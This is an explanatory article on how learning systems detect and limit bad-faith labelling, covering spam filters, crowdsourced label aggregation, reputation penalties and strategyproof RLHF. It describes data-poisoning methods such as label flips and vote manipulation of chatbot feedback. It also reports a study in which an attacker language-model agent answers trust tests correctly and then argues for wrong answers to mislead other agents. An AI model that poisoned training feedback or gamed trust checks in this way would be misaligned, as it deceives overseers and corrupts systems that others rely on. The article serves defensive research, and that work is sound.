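# How learning systems detect and limit bad-faith labelling by their users

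## What bad-faith labelling is and how a label changes a model

Many computer systems keep learning from people after release. An e-mail program adjusts its junk filter when a user moves a message out of the junk folder. The company behind a chatbot collects the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes under its answers and trains later versions on them. Each of these signals is a label, and anyone who supplies one, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user, is a labeller. Bad-faith labelling means giving labels one does not believe, in order to change what the system learns or to collect a reward without doing the work. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* recounts a well-known case from 2016, in which malicious users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours.

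Bad-faith labels are hard to catch because people also give wrong or odd labels for many innocent reasons. Catching them also requires a trusted reference, meaning something treated as reliable when checking a label. The reference can be checked answers, a sensor, other people, a prior assumption or the system's own model, and any of these can be wrong.

### The learning loop

The junk filter in Thunderbird, an e-mail program, is a convenient example because the same person uses it and trains it. The filter predicts whether each incoming message is junk and files it accordingly. If the user disagrees, they click a button, and the program stores the correction and updates the filter. According to Mozilla's *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*, the filter combines a Bayes algorithm with the user's own marks. It works poorly unless the user marks good messages as well as junk, and deleting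 a message does not train it.

For each word, a simple Bayes filter records the share of junk messages that contain it, *j*, and the share of good messages that contain it, *g*. The word's junk score is *j* / (*j* + *g*), and the filter combines the scores of all the words in a message to classify it. Suppose the user has marked 100 messages as junk and 100 as good, and the word "invoice" occurs in ten of each. Its score is 0.5, which is no evidence either way. Ten genuine invoices then arrive. If the user marks them as good, *j* stays at 10/100, *g* rises to 20/110, and the score falls to about 0.35. If the user marks them as junk, *j* rises to 20/110, *g* stays at 10/100, and the score rises to about 0.65. The word is then evidence for junk, as strong as the evidence for a good message that correct labels would have produced. The filter would store the same counts whether the user lied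 or misread all ten invoices.

*Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that predicts where a phone's user is and asks for a label only when the prediction is uncertain. If the answer looks suspicious, the algorithm asks the user to reconsider, a method known as skeptical learning, and then stores the final answer. The paper defines label noise as any label that differs from the true one, and lists inattention, failure to understand the question and the wish to give a socially desirable answer as causes. Because the definition doesn't depend on motive, it also covers deliberate lies.

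### Six causes of a surprising label

Suppose the Thunderbird user has kept every monthly statement from a bank for years and today marks one as junk. The label conflicts with the filter's prediction and with the user's own past choices. The user may have pressed the J key by accident, since a single press marks a message as junk. They may have been clearing forty messages without reading them, or they may have thought the "junk" button meant "finished with".

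A fourth possibility is that circumstances have changed. The bank may have started to fill its statements with advertising, or the user may have closed the account and no longer want them. Mozilla advises regular retraining because junk mail keeps changing, so a filter that rejected every label that conflicted with earlier ones would soon be out of date. The fifth is honest disagreement, where the user regards all mail from banks as junk, though most people would not. The sixth is bad faith, where the user wants the statement, knows it is not junk, and marks it as junk anyway.

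Honest disagreement deserves more weight than older methods gave it. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that the classic techniques for estimating labellers' competence treat disagreement as error, although many tasks allow more than one sincere answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, cited in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), asked people whether one sentence follows from another. They found more disagreement than noise alone could explain, and it persisted as they collected more ratings.

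Researchers have made some progress in separating the innocent causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts:

*error* = *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

Here *β* is the item's difficulty, *ρ* is the labeller's stable tendency, and *σ* is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as fatigue. In their example, a labeller without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, which illustrates *ρ*. The same labeller gets a claim about Venus right once and wrong once, which illustrates *σ*. The equation has no term for bad faith, so consistent lying falls under *ρ*, along with lack of expertise, and occasional lying falls under *σ*, along with fatigue.

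In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 123 people who had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task. They marked conversations as unsafe because the human wrote something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the labelling rules did not settle. Groups also differed in their judgements. Millennial raters, unlike older ones, tended to find it unsafe when the chatbot responded to a flat-earth claim with a friendly diversion. Rewording the labelling rules does not remove a difference in values, but Oesterling and colleagues concede that unclear rules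 and differing values are often hard to tell apart.

This scheme also omits bad faith, which may have been present in the data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality checks had marked 19 of the 123 raters in this dataset as spam, so some of those who seemed to misread the instructions may not have read them.

A single stored record contains only a message and the word "junk", so all six causes look identical in it. A longer history separates some of them. Slips tend to be scattered across unrelated messages, while a misunderstanding, an unusual but sincere opinion and persistent lying can each produce the same steady pattern. A change of mind appears as a shift in the user's labels from some date, but so does an honest user turning hostile or a stranger taking over the account. Inattention can look like laziness in a paid labeller,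 because in both cases the person answers without reading.

The damage a wrong entry does to a model's predictions also doesn't reveal whether the entry was deliberate. In *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025) altered records in a census dataset that a model uses to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Swapping two digits in one person's capital gain, from 2,635 to 6,235, reversed the prediction, though the change looks like a typing error. Giving another person a doctorate and a different country of origin left the prediction unchanged, though it looks like deliberate falsification. These errors are in the facts about a case rather than its label, but the same difficulty applies to labels. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues add that no dedicated dataset exists for studying intent, and that a manipulator who knows the system well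 can make false entries closely resemble honest errors.

### Motives, and what the labeller controls

People who label in bad faith want different things. In research on paid labelling, a spammer is someone who answers without doing the task, usually to be paid faster. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include intent. Among the definitions Fleisig and colleagues collect, one covers people who deliberately repeat a pattern to finish quickly, and another covers anyone whose labels are random, for whatever reason. In practice, the verdict often rests on agreement with others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) labels workers "malicious" if they matched the majority of the seven other people on the same Reddit posts less than a quarter of the time. The rule was based on an inspection that found prolific workers who saved effort by labelling posts without reading them. That is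 good evidence of spamming but no evidence of a wish to harm the model, and the rule itself measures only agreement.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes strategic labellers, who misreport their preferences about how a system should behave so that the finished system ends up closer to what they want. For example, a labeller might exaggerate a dislike to outweigh everyone else. The paper contrasts this with research on adversarial corruption, which assumes that an opponent has tampered with some fraction of the data, without taking the opponent's goals into account.

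A saboteur wants the model to be worse or to have a particular fault. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls attacks on a model during its training poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. Some of these attacks degrade the whole model. Others leave it working well except on a few chosen cases or when a hidden trigger appears in the input. The simplest method is the label flip, which replaces the correct label with a wrong one. NIST notes that ruining a whole model this way may take a large share of the training data, whereas several flipped examples can be enough to change the model's output on a chosen case. Monitoring overall accuracy usually catches attacks that degrade the whole model but can easily miss those that affect only a few cases.

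The damage a labeller can do also depends on what they control. The Thunderbird user controls only the labels, and so can mislabel only the messages that happen to arrive. Someone who also controls the content being labelled has much more freedom. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies chatbot users who both write a message and say whether it is safe. These users can write a message specifically to teach the system a wrong lesson, then mislabel it.

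A user of a modern chatbot typically controls the prompt and a vote on the response. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the model writes the response, so an attacker cannot insert a false sentence directly into the training data. The model has to produce the sentence before the attacker can reward it. This does limit attackers, but less than it seems to, because the wording of a prompt strongly affects the response.

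Bad-faith labelling does not include attacks in which the attacker controls an example but not its label, though the effect can be similar. NIST describes a 2008 attack on e-mail filters in which the attacker fills junk mail with words from ordinary correspondence. The label "junk" is correct, but learning from these messages makes the filter start throwing away good mail.

### One operator or many labellers

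Thunderbird's filter has an operator, a single person who does all or most of the teaching, while Gmail's has millions of labellers. Google (2007) explained on its Gmail blog that it combines each spam report with other people's reports about the same message or sender, and blocks similar mail once many people have complained.

An operator who deliberately mislabels mail in a personal filter mostly harms himself or herself, by losing wanted mail or letting junk in, though people who write to the operator may also suffer when their messages vanish. The operator seldom has much to gain unless someone pays for the labels. In the study by Bontempelli and colleagues, students received €30 if they answered at least 75% of the questions, which rewards answering more than accuracy. In a shared system, the person who mislabels bears little of the harm. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein,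 2018) describes people who file false reports to get a competitor's content penalised, which harms the competitor and everyone who wanted to see that content.

Shared and personal systems also differ in what they can check a user's labels against. A shared system can compare one person's labels with everyone else's, though it may then treat a sincere minority as dishonest. A personal system often can't make this comparison, because the correct label can depend on the user. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of a student and a professor in the same room, where the correct label for the current activity is "listening" for one and "speaking" for the other. Their system therefore trains a separate model on each user's data, and has to judge new answers against sensor readings and that user's earlier answers.

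### Preference data and RLHF

For language models the label is often a preference. Preference data record which of two answers a person liked better, or whether the person gave a single answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The usual model of paired choices gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, *r*, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at

*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))).

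If the scores are equal, the probability of picking *a* is 50%. If *a* is ahead by one point, it is about 73%, so an honest person will still pick the lower-scoring answer more than a quarter of the time. One odd preference is therefore very weak evidence of bad faith, and a question of taste may have no correct answer to check it against.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these records to change how a language model behaves. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluently, collects people's preferences between its answers, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward people would give an answer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted reward, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs or votes. Hillel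 and colleagues note that providers often collect this feedback from ordinary users as well as paid workers, and retrain periodically on what has accumulated. The delay gives a provider time to inspect votes before they take effect, unlike with a filter that updates at every click. But once a vote has been used in training, it affects the answers everyone receives. Hillel and colleagues dispute the common assumption that the number of voters dilutes any one voter's influence.

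### Four kinds of evidence about intent

Theoretical work can stipulate a labeller's intent. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each labeller true preferences and reported preferences, and define misreporting as the difference between them. They define this difference over the probabilities that generate the labels, because reversing individual labels afterwards would be hard to distinguish from correcting noise. Proofs based on such definitions can show what a labeller could gain by lying and whether a given rule removes that gain. They cannot show how many real labellers lie, and they hold only where their assumptions do.

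Ju and colleagues mixed simulated helpers with several types of simulated "trolls", their word for users who label carelessly or maliciously. Because they knew which user was which, they could count exactly how many bad labels a method caught and how many false alarms it raised, meaning honest labels it wrongly treated as bad faith. But simulated users may not behave like real ones. Fleisig and colleagues found that most detection methods did far better on artificial spammers who answered at random than on ones who always gave the same answer. In their two real datasets, most of the known spammers had label patterns much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer.

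In studies with real people, researchers observe actual rather than invented behaviour, but they can no longer be certain of the motive. Bontempelli and colleagues could compare a student's stated location with the phone's GPS position. A mismatch shows that the label or the sensor was wrong, but not whether a student who gave a wrong label tapped it by mistake or preferred not to say where they were. Experimenters can remove the doubt about intent by instructing participants to lie, but people may lie differently when told to than when they have their own reason.

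Bad-faith labelling happens in deployed systems. Bursztein, writing about Gmail's defences, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead its filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Mistakes and sincere opinions poorly explain surges that large, particularly when someone profits from the result, so the surges are stronger evidence of intent than any single label could be. However, the count includes only attempts that the company detected and chose to publish, and a lone user who lies about a few messages would be very unlikely to appear in it.

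## Theory of what labels alone can reveal about a labeller

### One user, with the truth known

Detection is easiest when the system can check every label against a known answer. Suppose honest users disagree with the truth 10% of the time, through slips and misreadings. Suppose also that 5% of users are label-flippers who disagree with it 80% of the time and leave the rest of their labels correct. The system checks ten labels from one user and finds *k* disagreements. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that this user is a flipper:

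*odds* = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.80 / 0.10)^*k* × (0.20 / 0.90)^(10 − *k*)

The first factor, 1 to 19, is the odds of bad faith before the system has checked any labels. Each disagreement multiplies the odds by 8, because flippers disagree with the truth eight times as often as honest users. Each agreement multiplies them by 2/9. In ten labels, four disagreements give a 2.5% chance of bad faith, five give 48% (odds of about 0.93), and six give 97% (odds of about 34 to 1). The chance rises this fast because replacing one agreement with a disagreement multiplies the odds by 36.

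A system that accused everyone with six or more disagreements would wrongly accuse about one honest user in 6,800 and miss about 3% of flippers. Those rates depend on two assumptions that real users often break. The formula treats the ten labels as independent, but a user who misreads one instruction may mislabel every message it applies to, so a single mistake can produce six disagreements. The formula also allows only two kinds of user. Suppose that another 5% are sincere people with unusual standards, who disagree with the official answers 60% of the time. A user with six disagreements would then have only a 26% chance of being a flipper and a 73% chance of being a sincere dissenter.

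### Judging a user by a model the user trained

A personal system seldom has checked answers. Thunderbird's junk filter can compare a new label only with its own prediction, which it learned from the same person's earlier labels. If a flipper starts on the first day, the model learns the false label, because that is the one the user gives most often, and the user then disagrees with the model 20% of the time instead of 80%. For two disagreements in ten, the formula above gives a 0.002% chance of bad faith. Someone who flipped every label would never disagree with the model, and would look more reliable than an honest user who slips once in ten. If that person later began to label honestly, they would disagree with the model and the system's estimate of bad faith would rise.

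Comparing a user's labels with their earlier ones shows only that the labelling has changed, not why. To detect a lie told consistently from the start, the system needs information that the user did not supply. A sensor can provide this only if the system knows what the readings mean without relying on the user's labels. For example, location readings can contradict a student who falsely claims to be in the library if the system has a map with the library's coordinates, but not if it learned from that student which coordinates count as "library".

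### Many labellers and a hidden truth

When several people label the same items, each person's labels can be checked against the others'. A majority vote is the simplest way to combine them, but it gives a careless labeller as much weight as an expert. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) instead estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together. It applies this method to medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. According to *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018), Dawid and Skene's model has become a standard framework for theoretical work on paid labelling.

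The model assumes that every item has a hidden true class, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a chatbot message. It contains the share of items in each class and a table of error rates for each labeller. In the notation of Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software package that combines labels, an entry in labeller *w*'s table is

*e*_*w*[*k*, *c*] = the probability that *w* answers *k* when the true class is *c*.

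With two classes, each table reduces to two numbers: how often the labeller calls a safe message safe, and how often they call an unsafe message safe. Statisticians call models with a hidden category of this kind latent class models. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowed one from automated essay scoring, where graders differ in strictness, and applied it to simulated chatbot users.

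Expectation-maximisation, or EM, estimates the hidden classes and the tables by turns:

1. Begin with a rough probability for each message, usually the share of its labellers who called it safe.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and work out each labeller's table. A message that is 70% likely to be safe counts as 0.7 of a safe message and 0.3 of an unsafe one. The same tallies give the overall share of safe messages.
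3. Treat the tables as correct and use Bayes' rule to recompute the probability that each message is safe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, unlike in a majority vote, one accurate labeller can outweigh two weaker ones. Suppose half of all messages are safe, two labellers are right 60% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The two weaker labellers call a message safe and the stronger one calls it unsafe. If the message is safe, the chance of these answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The message is therefore only 11% likely to be safe.

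Ilagan notes that EM is a local search, so it can settle on different answers from different starting points, although Dawid and Skene describe it as a slow but sure way to reach the best-fitting estimates. Starting from vote shares favours the majority's labels from the outset. The model also assumes that labellers answer independently once the true class is fixed. Two accounts that copy each other break this assumption, but the model still treats their labels as independent evidence.

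The method also needs a lot of overlap. The version Ilagan used requires at least twice as many messages as labellers, and every labeller must have used both labels, so anyone who called everything safe has to be dropped before fitting.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Even with unlimited data, the model cannot show which of its two hidden groups is the safe one. Take three labellers and suppose that 70% of messages are safe. Labellers 1 and 2 are honest. They call 90% of safe messages safe and 10% of unsafe messages safe. Labeller 3 is a flipper, who calls 20% of safe messages safe and 80% of unsafe ones. The chance that the three answer "safe, safe, unsafe" is the sum of two cases, one for a safe message and one for an unsafe message:

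0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4542

Now exchange the names of the classes. Only 30% of messages are safe. Labellers 1 and 2 call 10% of safe messages safe and 90% of unsafe ones, and labeller 3 calls 80% of safe messages safe and 20% of unsafe ones. The same answers now have the chance

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.4542

The two terms have changed places. The same swap works for each of the eight possible sets of answers, whatever the starting numbers, so both explanations predict the same data. Labeller 3 is the liar in one explanation, while labellers 1 and 2 are the liars in the other. Collecting more labels makes the estimates of the error rates more precise but doesn't help to choose between the two explanations. With three classes there are six such explanations, one for each way of assigning the class names.

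Some labellers can be detected despite this symmetry. A spammer who answers at random, or someone who always gives the same answer, calls the same share of messages safe in both groups, so swapping the groups leaves that person's table unchanged. Given enough overlap and labellers who answer independently, labels alone can therefore show that a person's answers carry no information. They can also show that two camps contradict each other, but not which camp is right.

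### What can break the tie

Ghosh, Kale and McAfee studied how a website could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to find abusive comments in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2011). They point out that no method can beat guessing if the website knows nothing about the raters. The website can do better than guessing if it can identify one rater who is right more than half the time, even if it does not know exactly how accurate that rater is.

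Their method needs little from the trusted rater. Each vote is +1 or −1, and *ψ* is the probability that a given rater is right. The product of that rater's votes on two comments is on average (2*ψ* − 1)² if the comments are of the same kind, both good or both abusive, and −(2*ψ* − 1)² if they are of different kinds. The square is 0.64 whether the rater is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and zero if the rater guesses. Adding up the products over all raters therefore sorts the comments into two groups, and people who consistently vote the wrong way help as much as honest ones. The website needs the trusted rater only to decide which group is good and which is abusive, and it picks the assignment that agrees better with that person's votes.

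A trusted rater who is often wrong can still do this job, given enough votes. For 95% confidence, one condition of the theorem by Ghosh and colleagues requires about 880 comments if the trusted rater is right 60% of the time, and about 55 if the rater is right 90% of the time. But if someone takes over the trusted account and starts to vote the wrong way, the website may swap the names of the groups and get nearly every verdict wrong. The guarantee against colluding raters is also limited. If ten colluders join 1,000 raters who are right 90% of the time, the theorem's upper bound on the share of misjudged comments rises by about nine percentage points. The real damage may be much smaller than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

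Comparing labels with checked answers identifies the groups more directly and also measures each labeller's accuracy. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) note in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that obtaining enough checked answers can be difficult and expensive. A saboteur who recognises the test items can answer those correctly and lie about the rest. Where a question has several sincere answers, the checked answer is only the checker's opinion.

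Other systems rely on an honest majority. This costs nothing, but it fails if one person can open many accounts. Jagabathula and colleagues define the truth in subjective cases as the population's majority opinion, so a sincere dissenter counts as wrong.

A method can also make an assumption about the items instead of the people. Ilagan assumes that the larger group of messages is the safe one, because any decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. In the example above, this selects the explanation in which 70% of messages are safe and labeller 3 is the flipper. The method can then work even when most users are trolls, which Ilagan's simulations confirm for trolls who lie consistently. But it can fail if a small batch happens to contain mostly unsafe messages, or if users deliberately provoke the chatbot. It would then treat honest users as trolls and trolls as honest.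 Ilagan concludes that either kind of assumption requires putting trust somewhere.

### Reputation scores built from disagreement

The latent class model assumes that a labeller's error rates stay the same from item to item. But a saboteur might label the first few items accurately and the rest at random, or look at other people's answers before choosing. An earlier paper by Jagabathula's team, *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), therefore makes no assumption about how dishonest people label. It gives each labeller a penalty based on conflicts, which are items that received at least two different answers. A higher penalty means a lower reputation score, which is meant to show how adversarial a person's labelling is, as distinct from how accurate it is. The system can remove the people with the highest penalties and then combine the remaining labels by any method.

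The paper offers two ways to assign penalties. Under the soft penalty, the people on each side of a conflict share one unit equally. If four people call a message safe and a fifth calls it unsafe, the four receive 1/4 each and the fifth receives 1. A labeller's final penalty is the average over all their conflicts, so labelling a lot does not in itself raise it.

The soft penalty does not punish people for calling every message safe if everyone who labelled those messages agreed. An obvious alternative for dealing with lazy labellers is to remove everyone who has called every message safe. Jagabathula and colleagues show that this rule can misjudge almost everybody, because many honest people may have received only safe messages.

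Colluders can defeat the soft penalty, even as a small minority. Suppose 30 honest people each label ten of 100 messages correctly, so that every message has three honest labels. Four colluders then label every message wrongly. They are only four of the 34 labellers, but they outnumber the honest labellers four to three on every message. Each honest person's penalty is 1/3 and each colluder's is 1/4, so a filter that removes the labellers with the highest penalties removes honest people.

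The hard penalty is designed for this attack. For each conflict, it assigns one whole unit to a single person on each side, spreading the units as evenly as possible across labellers. Formally, it minimises the sum of *d*(*d* + 1)/2 over all labellers, where *d* is the number of units a person receives. Each person's units are then added up instead of averaged. In the example, the 30 honest people receive 100 units in total, or three or four each, and the four colluders receive another 100, or 25 each. The colluders' totals are high because they had to label everything to outvote honest people everywhere. An honest person who labels far more than others is also at greater risk under this rule, particularly if few people share their side of a conflict.

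The guarantees for the soft penalty assume that everyone labels the same number of items, that each item receives the same number of labels, and that an honest person is equally accurate on every item. If all labellers are honest and right more than half the time on average, those with higher accuracy have lower expected penalties. If the dishonest ones call everything safe, the honest ones have lower expected penalties only when two conditions hold. The first is

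(*share of honest labellers*) × (*their average accuracy*) > 1/2

With honest labellers who are right 80% of the time, this requires more than 62.5% of all labellers to be honest.

The second condition limits the share of messages that can really be safe, because a person who calls everything safe is right more often as that share rises. Suppose 80% of labellers are honest, the honest ones are right 80% of the time, and each message receives ten labels. The limit is then about 54%, according to the formula in the 2017 paper. Above that limit, someone who calls everything safe without reading receives a lower expected penalty than an honest labeller, despite being much less accurate. If the honest labellers are right 95% of the time, the limit rises to about 87%. A chatbot whose messages are 90% safe would exceed both limits.

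Even when both conditions hold, the method cannot distinguish a weak but honest labeller from a dishonest one. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that with many labellers, each of whom labels enough items, a suitable cut-off catches nearly everyone who labels everything safe and clears nearly every honest labeller with above-average accuracy. It can still remove honest labellers with low accuracy. This may be acceptable if the only goal is clean labels, but those removals are false alarms if the system treats a low score as evidence of bad faith.

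The strongest attackers in the analysis collude, have unlimited computing power and know every honest label before they choose their own. If there is one honest labeller and one attacker who always gives the opposite answer, the attacker has deliberately recreated the label swap, and no rule that uses only the labels can do better than guessing. More generally, *k* attackers can imitate *k* honest people. If the same five people supplied all the honest labels on 100 messages, five attackers could, in the worst case, make any such rule mislabel at least 50 of them. This lower bound falls to zero if every message has more honest labellers than there are attackers. Honest labels spread across many people therefore protect a system better than the same number from a few.

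The hard penalty puts an upper limit on the damage. In the example with 30 honest people and four colluders, the method can settle each message by siding with whichever of the two chosen people has the lower total. The colluders' attack then changes no messages. According to the theorem in the 2014 paper, no other attack by four people could change more than 32 of the 100. That figure assumes that honest labellers never make a mistake. The 2017 paper's theorem for the general case allows honest labellers who are either always right or guess at random.

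### Earning trust and then abusing it

Reputation scores are useful only where people come back. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* contrasts Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks where workers don't stay long, with peer grading and online ratings, where a system can later use what it has learned about a person. But people who come back can also plan ahead. Ghosh and colleagues describe raters who care about only one item, such as a spammer's own post, and first gain as much trust as possible by rating everything else accurately.

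The reward for this patience can be large. If raters' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best way to combine their votes gives each rater the weight

*w* = ½ log(*ψ* / (1 − *ψ*))

where *ψ* is again the probability of being right. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 99% has a weight of about 2.3, and one with 60% has a weight of about 0.2. One false vote from the trusted rater outweighs eleven true votes from the others. Capping the estimates at 90% would reduce this to about five, though it would also waste some of what a truly excellent rater knows.

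Another defence is to forget old behaviour. Suppose a system checks every label, counts it as 1 if correct and 0 if false, and excludes anyone whose score falls below 0.8. It could average a person's whole history, or it could update the score after each label by the rule

*new score* = *λ* × *old score* + (1 − *λ*) × *latest result*

where a smaller *λ* means a shorter memory. The table follows a labeller who gives 200 correct labels and then nothing but false ones. For comparison, it gives the typical fluctuation (one standard deviation) in the score of an honest labeller who is wrong 10% of the time.

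| Memory | False labels before exclusion | Fluctuation in an honest labeller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history of 200 labels | 51 | 2 points |
| *λ* = 0.98 | 12 | 3 points |
| *λ* = 0.90 | 3 | 7 points |

The short memory stops the traitor quickly, but it also excludes honest labellers, who fall from a typical score of 0.9 to below the threshold after two mistakes in a row. Scores also recover quickly. A score of zero climbs back above 0.8 after 16 correct labels at *λ* = 0.90, compared with 80 at *λ* = 0.98. No setting of *λ* helps against a saboteur who lies in one label out of ten, because the score looks the same as that of an honest person with a 10% error rate. The saboteur can still aim every lie at the same target, unlike the honest person, whose mistakes are more or less random.

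The clearest recent test of betrayal used AI agents rather than human labellers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) had small groups of language models discuss multiple-choice questions while one of them, the attacker, argued for a wrong answer. Before the discussions, the system's owner scored every agent on ten questions with known answers, then attached a trust weight to each agent's messages and instructed the others to follow the high-trust consensus. The study measured how often the attacker turned another agent's correct answer into a wrong one.

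These fixed weights worked well against an attacker that argued for wrong answers throughout. With agents built on GPT-5 mini, they cut the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the ten test questions correctly and began its attack afterwards, its success rate rose to 83%, far above the rate without trust weights, because the other agents now had instructions to believe it. The same reversal occurred with all five models tested. However, the experiment assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows exactly when the test takes place.

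Abedini and colleagues then kept updating the weights by checking a random 20% of the later questions, so the attacker could not predict which answers would be checked. This reduced the attacker's success rate with GPT-5 mini to 35%. The updated weights made the group safer than having no trust weights with two of the five models, but with the other three, including GPT-5 mini, the attacker still did better than it had without weights.

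*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which also studies AI agents, is more encouraging about detection. In repeated negotiations, a classical reputation score reliably identified a covert adversary under every condition tested.

The percentages from these experiments are weak evidence about people, who do not read trust weights in a prompt and may lie less persistently than an agent instructed to lie. Frozen trust should also be a weakness with people, because any system that fixes a person's weight after a test will keep applying it whatever the person does next. Random checks correct the weight only if they include the items the person lies about. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that detecting an attacker who wants to influence only a few specific decisions, of a kind the test questions do not cover, would probably require more advanced methods.

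## Theory of making honest labelling the best choice

A system does not have to detect dishonest labellers if lying gains them nothing. Suppose five people share a chatbot and each requests an answer length, on a scale with no upper limit. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. If the system averages the requests, honest requests give 4.6, but the person who wants 9 can get it by requesting 31. If the system uses the median, the middle request, the result is 4 whether that person requests 9, 31 or 1,000.

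The fifth person can move the median only by requesting less than 4, which would make the answers even shorter. The person who wants 2 can only move it up. Honesty is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, provided that each person prefers lengths closer to their ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit this insight to Moulin (1980).

Capping the scale also limits exaggeration. If 10 is the highest possible request, the fifth person can raise the average only from 4.6 to 4.8. But people still have an incentive to exaggerate within the cap. Using the median instead removes that incentive, though it ignores how strongly anyone feels.

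### One strategic labeller in RLHF

Training a language model involves many such settings at once, and the system has to infer what people want from their choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues model this with *k* labellers, each of whom compares *n* pairs of answers. Each answer has *d* known features, such as accuracy or politeness, and each labeller has a private weight for each feature. A labeller's reward from an answer is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum:

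*reward* = *weight*₁ × *feature*₁ + … + *weight*_*d* × *feature*_*d*

Honest labellers choose between answers with the probabilities that their true weights imply, while strategic labellers choose as if they had other weights. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise their own expected reward from the finished model by misreporting their weights like this, whatever the other labellers report. It is *ε*-strategyproof if a labeller can gain at most *ε* by lying.

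One of the paper's examples has two labellers. The first cares only about accuracy and the second only about politeness (feature names added for illustration), each with a weight of 1. Style A scores 1/2 on both features, while style B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on politeness. A system that maximises total reward picks A, which gives each labeller 1/2. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness, reporting a weight of −1 for it. The reported total for A falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the system switches to B. The liar's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the other labeller's falls to zero. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect whichever labeller is worst off.

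The damage can be far larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten labellers care about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares whether answers rhyme. Style A is accurate and has a total reward of almost exactly 1. Style B is inaccurate, rhymes throughout and mentions the product just enough to give the eleventh labeller a reward of 0.01. If that labeller pretends to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, B narrowly wins and the true total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01.

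This construction is used to prove that one strategic labeller can make a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare perform almost arbitrarily badly. It is a worst case that requires the liar to know roughly what the others will report, and a style that is strong in a feature nobody values.

### Why honesty has a price

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method must sometimes do badly. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. Under this theorem, if a voting rule can elect at least three different candidates and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always elects one particular voter's favourite.

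The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller whose reward is 1 for their favourite answer, just under 1 for their second choice and almost nothing for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeller or always choose between the same two answers.

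Both kinds of method can choose an answer with a very low total reward. A method that always follows labeller 1 picks that labeller's favourite, A, even if B is labeller 1's second choice and everyone else likes B best and A least. The total reward is then about 1, although B would give about *k*. A method restricted to two answers fails when nearly everyone considers both worthless. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the labellers may all have different favourites but share a second choice. Following a random labeller then gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give about *k*.

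In the worst case, a strategyproof method with ten labellers therefore achieves only a tenth of the best possible total, however many comparisons it collects. It may do better with typical labellers, because if they mostly agree, even a method that follows only one of them suits nearly everyone.

### The pessimistic median

The theorem applies to methods that must work for every possible set of preferences and answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the model can set each feature independently. For example, it could make an answer more or less accurate at any length. The achievable combinations then form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature.

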